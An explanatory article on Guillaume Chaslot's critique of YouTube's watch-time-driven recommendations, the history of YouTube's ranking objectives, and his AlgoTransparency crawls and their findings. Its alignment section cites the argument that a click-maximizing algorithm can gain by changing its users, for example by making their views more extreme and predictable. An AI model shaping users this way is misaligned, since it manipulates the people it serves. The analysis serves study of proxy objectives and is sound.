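# Guillaume Chaslot's critique of YouTube's recommendation algorithm and the AlgoTransparency project

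## Who Guillaume Chaslot is and what he says went wrong

Guillaume Chaslot is a French computer scientist who worked on YouTube's recommendation system in 2010 and 2011 and left Google, YouTube's owner, in 2013. He has argued since 2016 that the system promotes conspiracy theories and divisive videos because its designers built it to keep people watching. His project AlgoTransparency records which videos YouTube recommends and publishes the results. Writers on artificial intelligence often use his account as an example of a proxy objective gone wrong, where a system maximizes something easy to measure (here, viewing time) instead of what its designers or users want.

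A recommender system is software that chooses which items, in YouTube's case videos, to show each user. When someone opens the site, the software uses that person's viewing history, the time of day and the device to gather and rank candidate videos, as a YouTube director explained in PPC Land. Two people rarely get the same list. Beside the video that is playing is a column headed "Up next", which held 20 suggestions when MediaShift (2017) described it. If autoplay is on, the first suggestion starts when the current video ends. The company has said that recommendations account for 70% of the billion hours a day that people spend on YouTube, or about 700 million hours, according to AllSides' *YouTube Cut Down Misinformation. Then It Boosted Fox News* (2020). That figure covers music and cooking as well as politics, and it doesn't measure how many recommendations are bad. Recommender systems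 try to increase what the industry calls engagement, which is anything users do that a company can count, such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time.

### Career and departure

Chaslot wrote his doctorate on computer programs that play the board game Go and began working on YouTube's recommendations in 2010, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. *An enigmatic algorithm* (2019) dates that work to 2010 and 2011. He told KQED that he enjoyed the job at first. Then, he said, he noticed that the algorithms he worked on were promoting videos about a flat earth and the dangers of vaccines. He proposed a project to his manager that would get people out of filter bubbles, in which recommendations mostly repeat what a user already watches. The manager advised against it, but Chaslot went ahead, and he says Google fired him shortly afterwards.

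Google dismissed Chaslot in 2013, "citing his job performance", according to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's 2018 New York Times essay, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. Chaslot disputes that reason.

Accounts of his departure differ slightly. *An enigmatic algorithm* reports that he told NBC News the company shut down the diversity project because it did worse on watch time. It also says he was fired for asking too many questions about how the company managed the algorithm. HuffPost writes that he "left" after finding that management had "very little interest" in tools for recommending balanced content. These accounts can all be true. The dates are harder to reconcile. If his work on recommendations ended in 2011, a dismissal in 2013 did not come "shortly after" it, unless he kept the project going on the side. Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube has done too little, too late to fight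 misinformation* (2019) says he worked on the recommendation algorithms until he left.

Chaslot's and Google's public statements are not enough to establish whose account of his dismissal is correct. His critique depends mainly on the claim that a project to diversify recommendations lost out because it reduced viewing time, which could be true whether or not Google had good grounds to dismiss him.

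Chaslot began publishing his criticism earlier than many accounts suggest. His first analysis appeared on the blogging site Medium a few weeks after the American election of November 2016, according to The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022). By April 2017 he and five colleagues at the French non-profit Data For Good were posting results on the French presidential race. Tufekci's essay on algorithmic radicalization appeared in March 2018 and cited Chaslot as part of the first evidence for her suspicion. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studies YouTube, reversed this order in *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* (2020), writing that Tufekci first articulated the theory and that Chaslot later corroborated it.

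Chaslot's critique reached a larger audience in 2018. In February, The Wall Street Journal published an investigation with the help of a former YouTube engineer (Fortune, 2018). In March, VICE News' *How YouTube's algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories* (2018) put Chaslot on television.

### The feedback loop

Chaslot's argument begins with his team's target. "Total watch time was what we went for," he said in an interview quoted in *Spotlight on fake news and disinformation turns toward YouTube* (Ingram, 2018), adding that the team put very little effort into quality. The reason for this target was commercial, since the longer people watch, the more advertisements YouTube can show them.

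Total watch time gives more weight to people who watch more. Someone who watches for six hours adds as much as 36 people who watch for ten minutes each. A system that maximizes the total can therefore gain a lot by pleasing its heaviest viewers, even if they are few. In his 2016 post, which *An enigmatic algorithm* quotes, Chaslot warned that this could lead the system to favor values "particularly engaging for a small group of people at the cost of others". He later said that videos by "gurus", whose followers watch for hours at a time, rise in the recommendations even when their audience starts out small. In an interview with Talia Lavin, in *How YouTube facilitates right-wing radicalization*, he gave the conservative channel PragerU and the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson as examples.

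Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (2020) summarizes a talk from late 2019 in which Chaslot said that creators see which kinds of video do well and make more of them. Creators also have money at stake. HuffPost reported that a channel could earn advertising income once it had 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing within a year. Chaslot added that believers in a flat earth and opponents of vaccination form very active communities and put a great deal of work into their videos, which makes the videos better and more watchable. So the supply of such material grows, people watch more of it, the extra viewing leads the system to recommend still more, and the cycle repeats.

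Chaslot disputes the usual defence of recommender systems, that they only give people what they want. His own team used it. When the algorithm did something strange, such as recommending violent videos, "we just blamed it on the user", he told Lorica (2018), in *The importance of transparency and user control in machine learning*. This defence treats the algorithm as a mirror of society, but Chaslot says it enlarges some parts of life and hides others. If he is right about the loop, viewing figures cannot show whether the system only gives people what they want, because what people watch depends partly on what it has already shown them and on what creators have made in response.

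He adds a second mechanism, in which a video persuades someone that YouTube's competitors, such as newspapers and television, are lying. That person gives them up and spends the time on YouTube instead. "For the algorithm it's a super-cool win," he told KQED. Nobody has to program a preference for such videos or any notion of truth or politics into the software. But it does have to detect that people who see these videos go on to watch more. A system that credits each video only with its own minutes would miss most of the benefit, which comes later, in other videos.

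Chaslot told Lavin that "extremists are better for watch time." Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, denied in 2019 that extreme videos produce more engagement than others, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. At a conference in Brussels that spring, a Google spokesperson said the company's own studies found more engagement with quality content. Chaslot instead pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's acknowledgment that borderline content (material that comes close to breaking a platform's rules) was more engaging on Facebook. *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (TNW, 2019) reports that Google, the only party with the viewing records, would not answer when asked whether the same was true of YouTube.

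Even so, Mohan could be right about the average video and Chaslot about the loop, since the loop needs only a small number of very heavy viewers. The weaker part of Chaslot's argument is the step from those viewers to everyone else. YouTube tailors its recommendations to each viewer, and a system that did this perfectly would recommend flat-earth videos only to people who like them. For the loop to change what ordinary viewers see, the software must apply some of what it learns from heavy viewers to people who have shown no interest in such videos. Chaslot's account makes this plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

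### What he saw and what he worked out later

Chaslot witnessed some of this himself. He knew what his team was trying to maximize, heard colleagues explain away odd results, and made proposals that managers turned down. A former employee is a good source on such matters, and others have described something similar. Hunter Walk, a former head of product at YouTube, said in 2018 that he had once proposed showing news articles alongside conspiracy videos and that the company never did it, according to Ingram. Columbia Journalism Review, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reported in 2019 that several senior employees had left over the company's inaction on misinformation and that its leaders had repeatedly brushed such worries aside. Most of those sources were anonymous, but their accounts make it harder to dismiss Chaslot as one man with a grievance.

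His testimony is hard to reconcile with YouTube's timeline, though. YouTube made watch time its main measure for recommending videos in 2012, after he is supposed to have worked on recommendations. He was still at Google then, and engineers may well have been optimizing for watch time before it became the official measure. His interviews do not make clear which period he is describing.

It is also unclear how much of the conspiracy problem Chaslot recognized while he worked on YouTube. KQED's account and a profile in EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* both place the discovery during his employment. But he told the Washington Post that he grasped how severe the problem was only in 2014, the year after he left, on a long bus ride through France. *Two years after #Pizzagate showed the dangers of hateful conspiracies* (Timberg, Dwoskin and colleagues, 2018) recounts the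 ride. The man next to him was watching one autoplaying video after another about a secret government plan to kill a quarter of the population. Chaslot explained that the claim was false and that YouTube was simply showing him more of the same. The man seemed to follow, then replied, "But there are so many of them." The story illustrates well how repetition can pass for evidence, but Chaslot didn't need inside knowledge of YouTube to observe it.

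The rest of Chaslot's account is inference, though he is well qualified to make it. He told Lorica that extreme content performs well under a watch-time goal, but introduced the point as his personal opinion. In his remarks about gurus and about videos that discredit other media, he also reasons from how such a system works to what it would be expected to produce, without citing results from experiments inside YouTube.

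The system has also changed since Chaslot worked on it. Google Brain, the company's artificial intelligence division, took over the recommendations in 2015, according to Scientific American. YouTube told VICE News in 2018 that it still considered watch time but now also weighed user satisfaction. Chaslot can therefore describe the team's aims and habits only up to 2013 at the latest. He cannot know from his time there how often YouTube recommended conspiracy theories in 2016 or 2018, or whether the recommendations changed anyone's beliefs. With AlgoTransparency, he set out to measure how often YouTube made such recommendations, using evidence gathered from outside the company.

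### The remedies he proposes

Chaslot's first demand is that Google publish which videos it recommends. He told Lorica that if a friend posts something disturbing on Facebook, you see it and can object, but nobody sees what YouTube shows to other people. Publishing the recommendations would also let outsiders check his figures, which the company disputes. He does not think platforms should decide what to release, and he told EU DisinfoLab that change will require outside pressure. He has also called for a distinct legal status for companies that curate by algorithm. This fits his view, reported by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that many of the problems come from what the algorithms amplify.

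He would also change the algorithm's objective. YouTube could ask viewers whether they enjoyed a video or whether it helped them in their lives, and he expects extreme content to do worse on such questions. In April 2018 he complained to Lorica that YouTube did not even try alternatives of this kind. If the company's statement to VICE News a month earlier was accurate, he overstated the problem, because satisfaction already counted for something, though outsiders could not tell how much. Asking viewers for explicit judgments interrupts viewing, so a company that earns money from uninterrupted viewing has little reason to do it. In his 2019 talk he proposed merging the system that enforces YouTube's rules with the separate one that seeks engagement. He also wanted the merged system to use finer signals, such as the kinds of comments a video attracts and the reasons people give for reporting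 it.

The same talk included a test for any objective, which is to imagine what the system would do with unlimited data. Unlike a self-driving car built to arrive quickly and safely, one that earned money by showing advertisements to its passengers would favour longer routes and traffic jams.

Chaslot told TNW that the best short-term solution for viewers is to delete the recommendation function altogether, or at least limit it to channels they subscribe to and selections made by human editors. He has removed YouTube's recommendations from his own browser with an extension called Nudge, because he still clicks on them when they appear.

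## What YouTube's system was built to maximize

Chaslot says his team tried to maximize total watch time. This is the easiest part of his critique to check, because YouTube announced that target itself. The company and its engineers have also written extensively about what they measured before watch time and what they have added since.

### From clicks to watch time

When the engineering director Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team cared most about views. Engineers had set a machine-learning system to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply, as Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). But the team found that people were moving from one video to the next without finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a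 punch, get a man in his living room talking about the fight, and try another video. The software would count every click as a success, even when the video wasn't what the viewer wanted.

On March 15, 2012, YouTube switched to ranking suggested videos by watch time, and daily views fell by about 20%. One creator, who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, phoned Goodrow to complain that he would have to go back to work.

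Later that year, YouTube explained the change in a post for creators, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It said the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for example with cleavage in the thumbnail, over videos that held people's attention. YouTube also had a commercial reason. People were watching 4 billion hours of its videos a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do". In October, it began to rank search results by watch time too.

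The post for creators supports one part of Chaslot's theory, that videos attacking rival media benefit from the viewing that follows them. In 2012 YouTube told creators that it credited videos with later viewing by favoring those that led to longer sessions. But a session lasts hours at most, while the gain from persuading someone to give up newspapers would build up over months.

Goodrow's dates support Chaslot's account less. The team was maximizing clicks for at least part of 2010 and 2011, when Chaslot reportedly worked on recommendations. He may still have worked on watch time, either after the switch or during the data analysis and many meetings that came before it. YouTube's own posts establish watch time as the target from March 2012, so that point doesn't depend on his memory. His dates matter more for whether the target caused what he saw. If the system was already promoting flat-earth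 and anti-vaccine videos in 2010 or 2011, it did so while maximizing clicks, and watch time was not the cause.

### How the 2016 model scored a video

Four years after the switch, Google's engineers described a two-stage system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). The first stage picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, using the person's viewing and search history. The second scores each candidate, and YouTube shows the highest-scoring ones.

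The score is an estimate of how long the person will watch a video if YouTube shows it to them. Each showing counts as an impression, whether or not the person clicks. The engineers started from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, which are the impressions with a click divided by the impressions without one. The engineers instead weighted each clicked impression by the time the person then spent watching, and gave each unclicked impression a weight of one. If a video gets *N* impressions and *k* clicks, and the clicks lead to *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ minutes of viewing, the model learns

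odds = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₖ) / (*N* − *k*).

The expected watch time per impression is the same sum divided by *N*. People click on only a small share of the videos they see, so *k* is small compared with *N* and the two results are close.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. Video A gets more clicks, but people leave after a minute. Fewer people click on video B, but they stay for ten minutes.

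| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary odds of a click | 100/900 = 0.11 | 40/960 = 0.04 |
| Odds weighted by watch time | 100/900 = 0.11 | 400/960 = 0.42 |
| Minutes watched per impression | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A system that maximizes clicks ranks A first, while one that maximizes watch time ranks B first by a wide margin. The 2012 change was an improvement if A is the man in his living room and B is the fight, but B could as easily be a film claiming that vaccines are poison. Clicks and watch time don't measure whether a video is true or whether the viewer is glad to have watched it. The engineers knew this and wrote that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction" and had to work from noisy signals, according to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). They chose watch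 time because ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos.

The same arithmetic illustrates Chaslot's point about heavy viewers. If one person in 1,000 watched a video for 400 minutes and nobody else clicked, the weighted odds would be 400/999, or 0.40, almost the same as for video B. So a few devoted followers can raise a video's score substantially. But the model also uses each person's history, and the formula doesn't show how far such a video spreads beyond its fans.

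The 2016 model fits Chaslot's theory about rival media less well than the 2012 post does. The model's score counts only the minutes a person spends on the video itself, so a video that turned people against newspapers would not have ranked higher for doing so, unless some other part of the system gave credit for later viewing.

### Adding satisfaction

A YouTube spokeswoman later said that the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judges from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*). Covington and colleagues may therefore have described a system that YouTube was already changing.

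The next detailed account, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), describes a model that predicts several things about each candidate video at once. Some predictions concern engagement, such as whether the person will click and how long they will watch. Others concern satisfaction, such as whether the person will like the video, dismiss it or rate it highly. The system then multiplies the predictions together, using weights that engineers set by hand.

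The weights can change which video the system recommends. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is the expected minutes multiplied by the predicted star rating raised to some power. In the table, video A has 0.1 expected minutes and video B has 0.4. Suppose also that their predicted ratings are four stars and two stars. If the power is 1, B scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.4, but if the power is 3, A scores higher, by 6.4 to 3.2. At a power of 2 they tie. Zhao and colleagues didn't publish their weights. An outsider who knows that YouTube counts satisfaction, but not how heavily, cannot tell which of the two videos the system would recommend.

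In published results from live tests on YouTube, a new model design raised a measure of time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with a simpler and smaller model. Engagement and satisfaction can therefore rise together, at least when the change is a better model. The tests don't show what YouTube does when improving one would reduce the other.

Zhao and colleagues also concede a point that Chaslot has pressed against the idea that the algorithm only reflects what viewers want. They write that a person may watch a video simply because the system ranked it high, and that a model that learns from such viewing will favor whatever the old system favored. They corrected for one cause, people's habit of clicking on whatever is near the top of the list, and described the wider problem as open.

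Meanwhile, watch time was ceasing to be YouTube's only measure of success. People familiar with the company's plans told Bergen and Shaw that it had two new internal metrics by April 2019. One covered all time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify viewing that was good for people, but YouTube had not yet decided how to define it. Google uses such metrics to set staff pay as well as to build software, so a vague one is hard for employees to work towards. The company would not say whether it had dropped plain watch time.

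Goodrow gave a fuller account of "valued watchtime" on YouTube's blog in 2021. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their watch time as valued only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer a survey, so the company trains a model on the answers it has to predict everyone else's. It keeps some answers out of the training to check the predictions. The system also weights each signal differently for each person. If someone shares every video they watch, including the ones they rate badly, the system gives their shares little weight.

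This is close to what Chaslot had asked for, in the hope that extreme content would score worse. Becca Lewis, the Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw she doubted that it would. Loyal viewers like nearly everything their favorite channels put out. On the five latest videos of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, likes outnumbered dislikes by more than 30 to one. Those figures come from people who chose to watch the channel, and a survey of everyone YouTube recommended it to might look very different. But a personalized system predicts how satisfied each viewer will be, and a fan of Red Ice TV will be very satisfied with its videos.

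Goodrow accepted the point, writing that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. The company therefore overrides the satisfaction scores with separate judgments of quality. It has blocked racy or violent videos from recommendations since 2011, by his account, and in 2019 it began to demote borderline content. Chaslot remembers colleagues blaming the user when the system recommended violent videos, but given the 2011 date, some people at YouTube evidently thought the company was responsible for stopping such recommendations.

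### The objective since 2024

Google's recent papers put satisfaction first. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a ranking system that YouTube launched on the page where videos play and then on its home page and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. Its main reward is the user's satisfaction with what they watch, added up over time, with the more distant future counting for less. Secondary goals act as constraints. The system orders videos by the product of two numbers:

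- the chance that a person who stops at a video clicks on it, as opposed to leaving the list; and
- the "lift", meaning how much more reward the system expects from that person from then on if they click than if they leave.

The lift includes what people do later and elsewhere on YouTube, which the 2016 score left out. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of removing part of it by setting the value of leaving the list to zero, so that the system ignored what people would have gone on to watch anyway. Satisfaction from this page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. As with Goodrow's disappointed clickers, the system did better on a narrow measure and worse on the broad one, but Wu and colleagues measured the effect more cleanly.

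Satisfaction ratings are also flawed, because people give higher ratings to what they already know. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that predicts ratings will therefore keep recommending more of the same. Its method divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar to the viewer. For example, the system might predict 4.4 stars for a video from a favorite channel and 4.0 for one from a new channel. If familiar videos average 4.4 and unfamiliar ones 3.6, the adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.11, so the video from the new channel ranks higher.

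YouTube has launched this correction. It resembles the project that Chaslot says the company shut down because it did worse on watch time. This test also measured watch time, and Ren and colleagues report that it held steady while people spent a larger share of it on new material. Several of their confidence intervals do not contain the corresponding estimates, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The company now wants variety enough to build it into the system, but its engineers still check that it doesn't reduce watch time.

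On its help pages, YouTube says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Todd Beaupré, the director in charge of recommendations and growth, said in September 2026 that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that the company doesn't assume all time is valuable. He added that the weights change with the person and the device, so time spent may matter more on a television and a like may matter more on a phone. But when creators test different titles for a video, YouTube picks the winner by watch time per impression, according to PPC Land. YouTube's ranking model estimated the same quantity in 2016.

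Watch time was YouTube's declared main target from March 2012 until about 2016, and has been one of several since. The claim that YouTube's algorithm simply maximizes watch time therefore describes an older system. It is harder to say whether the newer one behaves very differently, because the company has published the factors it uses but not how much weight each one gets.

### YouTube as an example in AI alignment

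Designers settle for proxy objectives such as watch time because they can't directly measure what they or their users want. A proxy may track what people want well enough at first, but diverge from it once a powerful system optimizes for the proxy. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is largely about this problem, and its researchers often cite recommender systems as examples because so many people use them.

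Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing its users as well as by serving them, since people with extreme views are easier to predict. He is writing about social media in general, and YouTube had stopped using clicks as its main target in 2012. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), by Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky, includes YouTube's recommendations among its examples of harm from relying on metrics. Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020), by contrast, presents YouTube's satisfaction measures as an example of a platform changing its objective for the better.

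Chaslot's version of the example combines three claims that need separate evidence: that YouTube's target was watch time, that watch time differs from users' interests, and that maximizing watch time favored extreme content. The company's documents confirm the first claim for the years given above.

They also support the claim about users' interests. In 2012 YouTube treated more viewing as a sign that viewers were happier. By 2021 Goodrow was writing about viewers who regret the time they spend, and about nights when he had stayed up watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube would not have built a survey system to correct watch time if it had trusted that measure. But Goodrow didn't say how much viewing fails the four-star test, so the gap between watch time and satisfaction could be large or small. Users' interests are also not the only ones at stake, as his example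 of the satisfied flat-earther shows.

The company's evidence on extreme content is thin and mostly contradicts Chaslot. Goodrow repeated the company's denial that such content is more engaging on average, and added that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos that say the earth is round. Views are a poor test of engagement because they depend on how often YouTube shows a video, whereas the ranking model scores videos on minutes watched per impression.

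Goodrow also gave a figure for sensational tabloid videos, which YouTube noticed on people's home pages in 2015 and began to demote. Demoting them raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. This counts against the view that YouTube recommended sensational videos because they kept people watching. Yet a system built to raise watch time had been recommending them until staff intervened. One possible reason is that a model that scores each impression separately can rate a lurid video highly without accounting for the viewers it discourages from returning. If so, the system promoted these videos because it was bad at maximizing watch time, and Chaslot could be right about what YouTube recommended but wrong about why. Tabloid gossip differs from conspiracy theory, however, and Goodrow gave no figure for how demoting conspiracy videos affected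 total watch time.

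## What AlgoTransparency measured and how YouTube responded

YouTube publishes a video's view count but not how often it recommends the video, as MIT Technology Review noted in 2018. Chaslot began collecting recommendations himself in 2016 with a crawler, a program that opens YouTube pages, copies the recommendations and follows them to further videos.

### How the crawler works

The program searches YouTube for a phrase such as "global warming", opens the first few results and records the top suggestions in each "Up next" list. It then does the same with the suggested videos, to a set depth, and lists the 50 videos that came up most often. Chaslot put the code on GitHub under the account name pnbt. The example in its instructions, *Exploring YouTube recommendations*, starts from four search results, follows four recommendations from each video and goes four steps deep.

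For the French presidential election of 2017, the crawler followed the top three recommendations from each video, through six steps. A single starting video therefore led to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 recommendations, many of them repeats. Two-thirds came from the last step, so the results mostly show where a long chain of recommendations leads, and much less what someone sees beside the first video.

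The crawler has no viewing history, so YouTube can infer its tastes only from its search and the videos it has just opened. If YouTube still recommends conspiracy theories, a history of watching them isn't necessary to get those recommendations. That result would help support the weak step in Chaslot's theory, from devoted fans to everyone else.

### What the crawls found

Chaslot's best-known crawl covered the American election of 2016 and collected about 8,000 videos, half from searches for "Trump" and half from searches for "Clinton". In the post that The Markup quotes, he wrote that more than 80% of the recommended videos were favorable to Trump, whichever name the search began with. Reporters at The Guardian later went through 1,000 of the top recommendations one by one. They judged that 551 favored Trump, 92 favored Clinton and the rest were neutral or off the subject, according to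 Katzowitz, in *Did YouTube's recommended videos swing the election for Trump?*

Pro-Trump videos therefore made up 86% of the videos that took a side, but only 55% of all 1,000. Chaslot's figure probably leaves out the neutral videos too. Sorting videos by hand involves judgment, so another team might have classified some differently, but it would have to reclassify a great many to overturn a six-to-one ratio.

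YouTube told The Guardian that it strongly disagreed with the method, the data and the conclusions. It said its recommendations reflect what people search for, how many videos are available and what people choose to watch. This is a serious objection, because if people had uploaded six pro-Trump videos for every pro-Clinton one, picking election videos at random would have produced the same ratio. Chaslot had no count of uploads to compare with his results. YouTube could have made one but published nothing. Its argument about what people choose to watch is weaker, because the ranking influences those choices, as Google's own engineers conceded.

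The results of the French crawl can be roughly compared with opinion polls. Chaslot and his colleagues searched for each of the 11 candidates once a day from March 27 to April 10, 2017, and counted the names in the titles of the 1,542 most recommended videos. MediaShift reported that three candidates made up nearly 60% of the mentions: Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left, Marine Le Pen of the National Front, and François Asselineau, who wanted France to leave the European Union. They were mentioned most even in searches for other candidates. Asselineau had less than 1% in the polls, so his popularity with voters can't explain the result. But his supporters may have uploaded a lot of videos, and counting names in titles doesn't distinguish attacks on a candidate such as Le Pen from endorsements.

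Chaslot also compared YouTube's recommendations with Google search results in 2017. *Youtube and alternative facts*, a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, gives his figures. 70% of the recommended videos on climate change called it a hoax, compared with 25% of the first 20 Google results. When the query was whether the earth is flat or round, 90% of the recommended videos said it was flat. Chaslot looked at the top 20 recommendations for each query, so the climate figures compare 14 videos with five search results. Google also searches newspapers and scientific agencies that publish mainly in text, while few scientists make videos to prove that the earth is round.

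Chaslot chose the search phrases himself, and MIT Technology Review called them "cherry-picked". The results show that a curious person could quickly end up among videos full of nonsense, but not what share of all YouTube's recommendations was nonsense, because he didn't draw the phrases from what people actually search for.

Chaslot's largest number has the weakest basis. In February 2018 he wrote on Twitter that the algorithm had recommended videos by Alex Jones, the American broadcaster who called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax, more than 15 billion times. He did not include a calculation, and YouTube does not publish such totals. Two months later he told MIT Technology Review that a video with 2.5 million views might have had 50 million recommendations or only 500,000, a hundredfold difference. If he based his total on Jones's view counts, it could be wrong by a similar factor.

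In April 2019 Chaslot reported that YouTube had recommended a video by Russia Today, a Russian state broadcaster, more than half a million times from over 236 of the channels he monitored. The video was about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, which had come out a week earlier. Daring Fireball's *YouTube Gamed Into Recommending Russian Propaganda on Mueller Report* (2019) reprinted the claim. Chaslot's crawler opened one video per channel per day, so in a week it could have recorded at most about 1,650 recommendations of the video from 236 channels. The half million must therefore be an extrapolation, which makes it less certain than the number of channels.

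These results all describe YouTube's default recommendations. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, told The Markup that bots without a history can reveal something about the default settings, but that people don't encounter recommendations that way in daily life. Someone who never watches conspiracy videos may see fewer of them than the crawler did, and a believer would probably see many more.

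### YouTube's replies

*Fake news is part of a bigger problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2018) reports Chaslot's claim that representatives of Google and YouTube tried to talk The Guardian out of its story and promised a blog post refuting him. It says no such post had appeared. There was still none a year later. Chaslot is the only source for the promise. The lack of a rebuttal doesn't make his figures right, though Google could have answered him with the comparison his work lacked.

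The company's tone soon changed. Google thanked The Guardian for the story after Senator Mark Warner raised concerns about what YouTube was promoting. The Wall Street Journal also got some of the same results as Chaslot, and YouTube's recommendations manager replied that the company accepted its responsibility and had "more to do". AlgoTransparency lists the Journal's article among the reports that used its data, along with pieces in The New York Times and on NBC, so the article was not a fully independent check, and much of the press coverage relied on the same source.

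In April 2018 a YouTube spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review that the system had "changed substantially" in the five years since Chaslot left. That is a fair response to criticism based on his time at the company, but the crawls recorded what YouTube recommended after he left.

Neal Mohan gave a fuller defense to The New York Times in March 2019. Besides denying that extreme videos are more engaging, he called it "purely a myth" that YouTube deliberately promotes them, TheWrap reported. He said advertisers often avoid such videos, so the time people spend watching them doesn't earn money. Chaslot had never claimed that YouTube promoted them deliberately, and in 2017 he described the results as "an unintended consequence of the algorithm". A model that ranks videos by expected viewing time also counts that time equally whether or not it earns money.

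Mohan also said that the system doesn't consider how extreme a video is. Two months earlier, YouTube had promised to reduce such videos, and Gizmodo found it hard to see how it could do that without tracking them. In Chaslot's account, a system can favor extreme videos without measuring how extreme they are.

Mohan's last argument concerned the "rabbit hole", a path along which recommendations become steadily more extreme. He said the list beside a video also includes more mainstream choices and that moving toward the extreme is "not inevitable". According to Columbia Journalism Review, Brian Feldman replied in New York magazine that this assumes people choose what to watch, when recommendations and autoplay determine much of what they see. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) objected in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* that people who are offered a range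 of opinions tend to pick the ones they already hold. Mohan's statement is true, but a path that is not inevitable can still be common, and he didn't say how many people take it.

### The decision to recommend less borderline content

YouTube had already changed its policy by the time of that interview. *Up Next* (Kelleher, 2019) reports that on January 25, 2019, a day after a BuzzFeed investigation into YouTube's recommendations, the company promised to look more closely at how "Up next" leads people to conspiracy videos. YouTube said it would begin reducing recommendations of borderline content and of material that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos promoting phony miracle cures, claiming the earth is flat or giving false accounts of the September 11 attacks. The videos would stay on the site, where people could still find them through searches and subscriptions. The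 change would start with a small set of videos in the United States, and YouTube expected it to affect less than 1% of its content.

Human evaluators judge a sample of videos, and YouTube uses their judgments to train software to find similar videos. Up to nine evaluators assess each video in the sample, and doctors advise on medical claims.

Hale reports in *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube's Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* that Chaslot called the decision "a historic victory" and said it would save thousands of people from falling into rabbit holes. The decision was still less than he had asked for. YouTube kept its ranking objective and filtered some of the results, and outsiders still couldn't see what it recommended.

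In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that watch time of such content from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. A copy of the post on an Indian company blog, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), gives the same percentage for views rather than watch time. By December, the reported drop in watch time had reached 70%. A footnote to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that this figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, and covers only American viewers and only recommendations from channels they don't subscribe to.

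Some news reports made the cut sound larger. A Washington Post article in the South China Morning Post described it as a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline content, which would include viewing through searches and subscriptions. The article also noted that YouTube had not released the underlying figures, such as how much of this viewing remained. CJR's *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020) added that the company gave no exact numbers and did not define borderline content. YouTube said such content made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, a smaller share than meditation videos. People watch a billion hours a day on the site, so half a percent would be 5 million hours a day.

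### Checking the cuts from outside

Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, worked with Chaslot, by then at the Mozilla Foundation, to test YouTube's claims. They replaced his hand-picked search phrases with a list of channels. They started with the 250 English-language channels with the most subscribers and repeatedly added the new channel YouTube recommended most, until they had 12,000. They used a clustering program to pick out 1,103 news and information channels, such as CNN and the BBC, and added 43 by hand. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their crawler opened the latest video on each channel and collected the first 20 recommendations. They analyzed more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months, keeping the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day.

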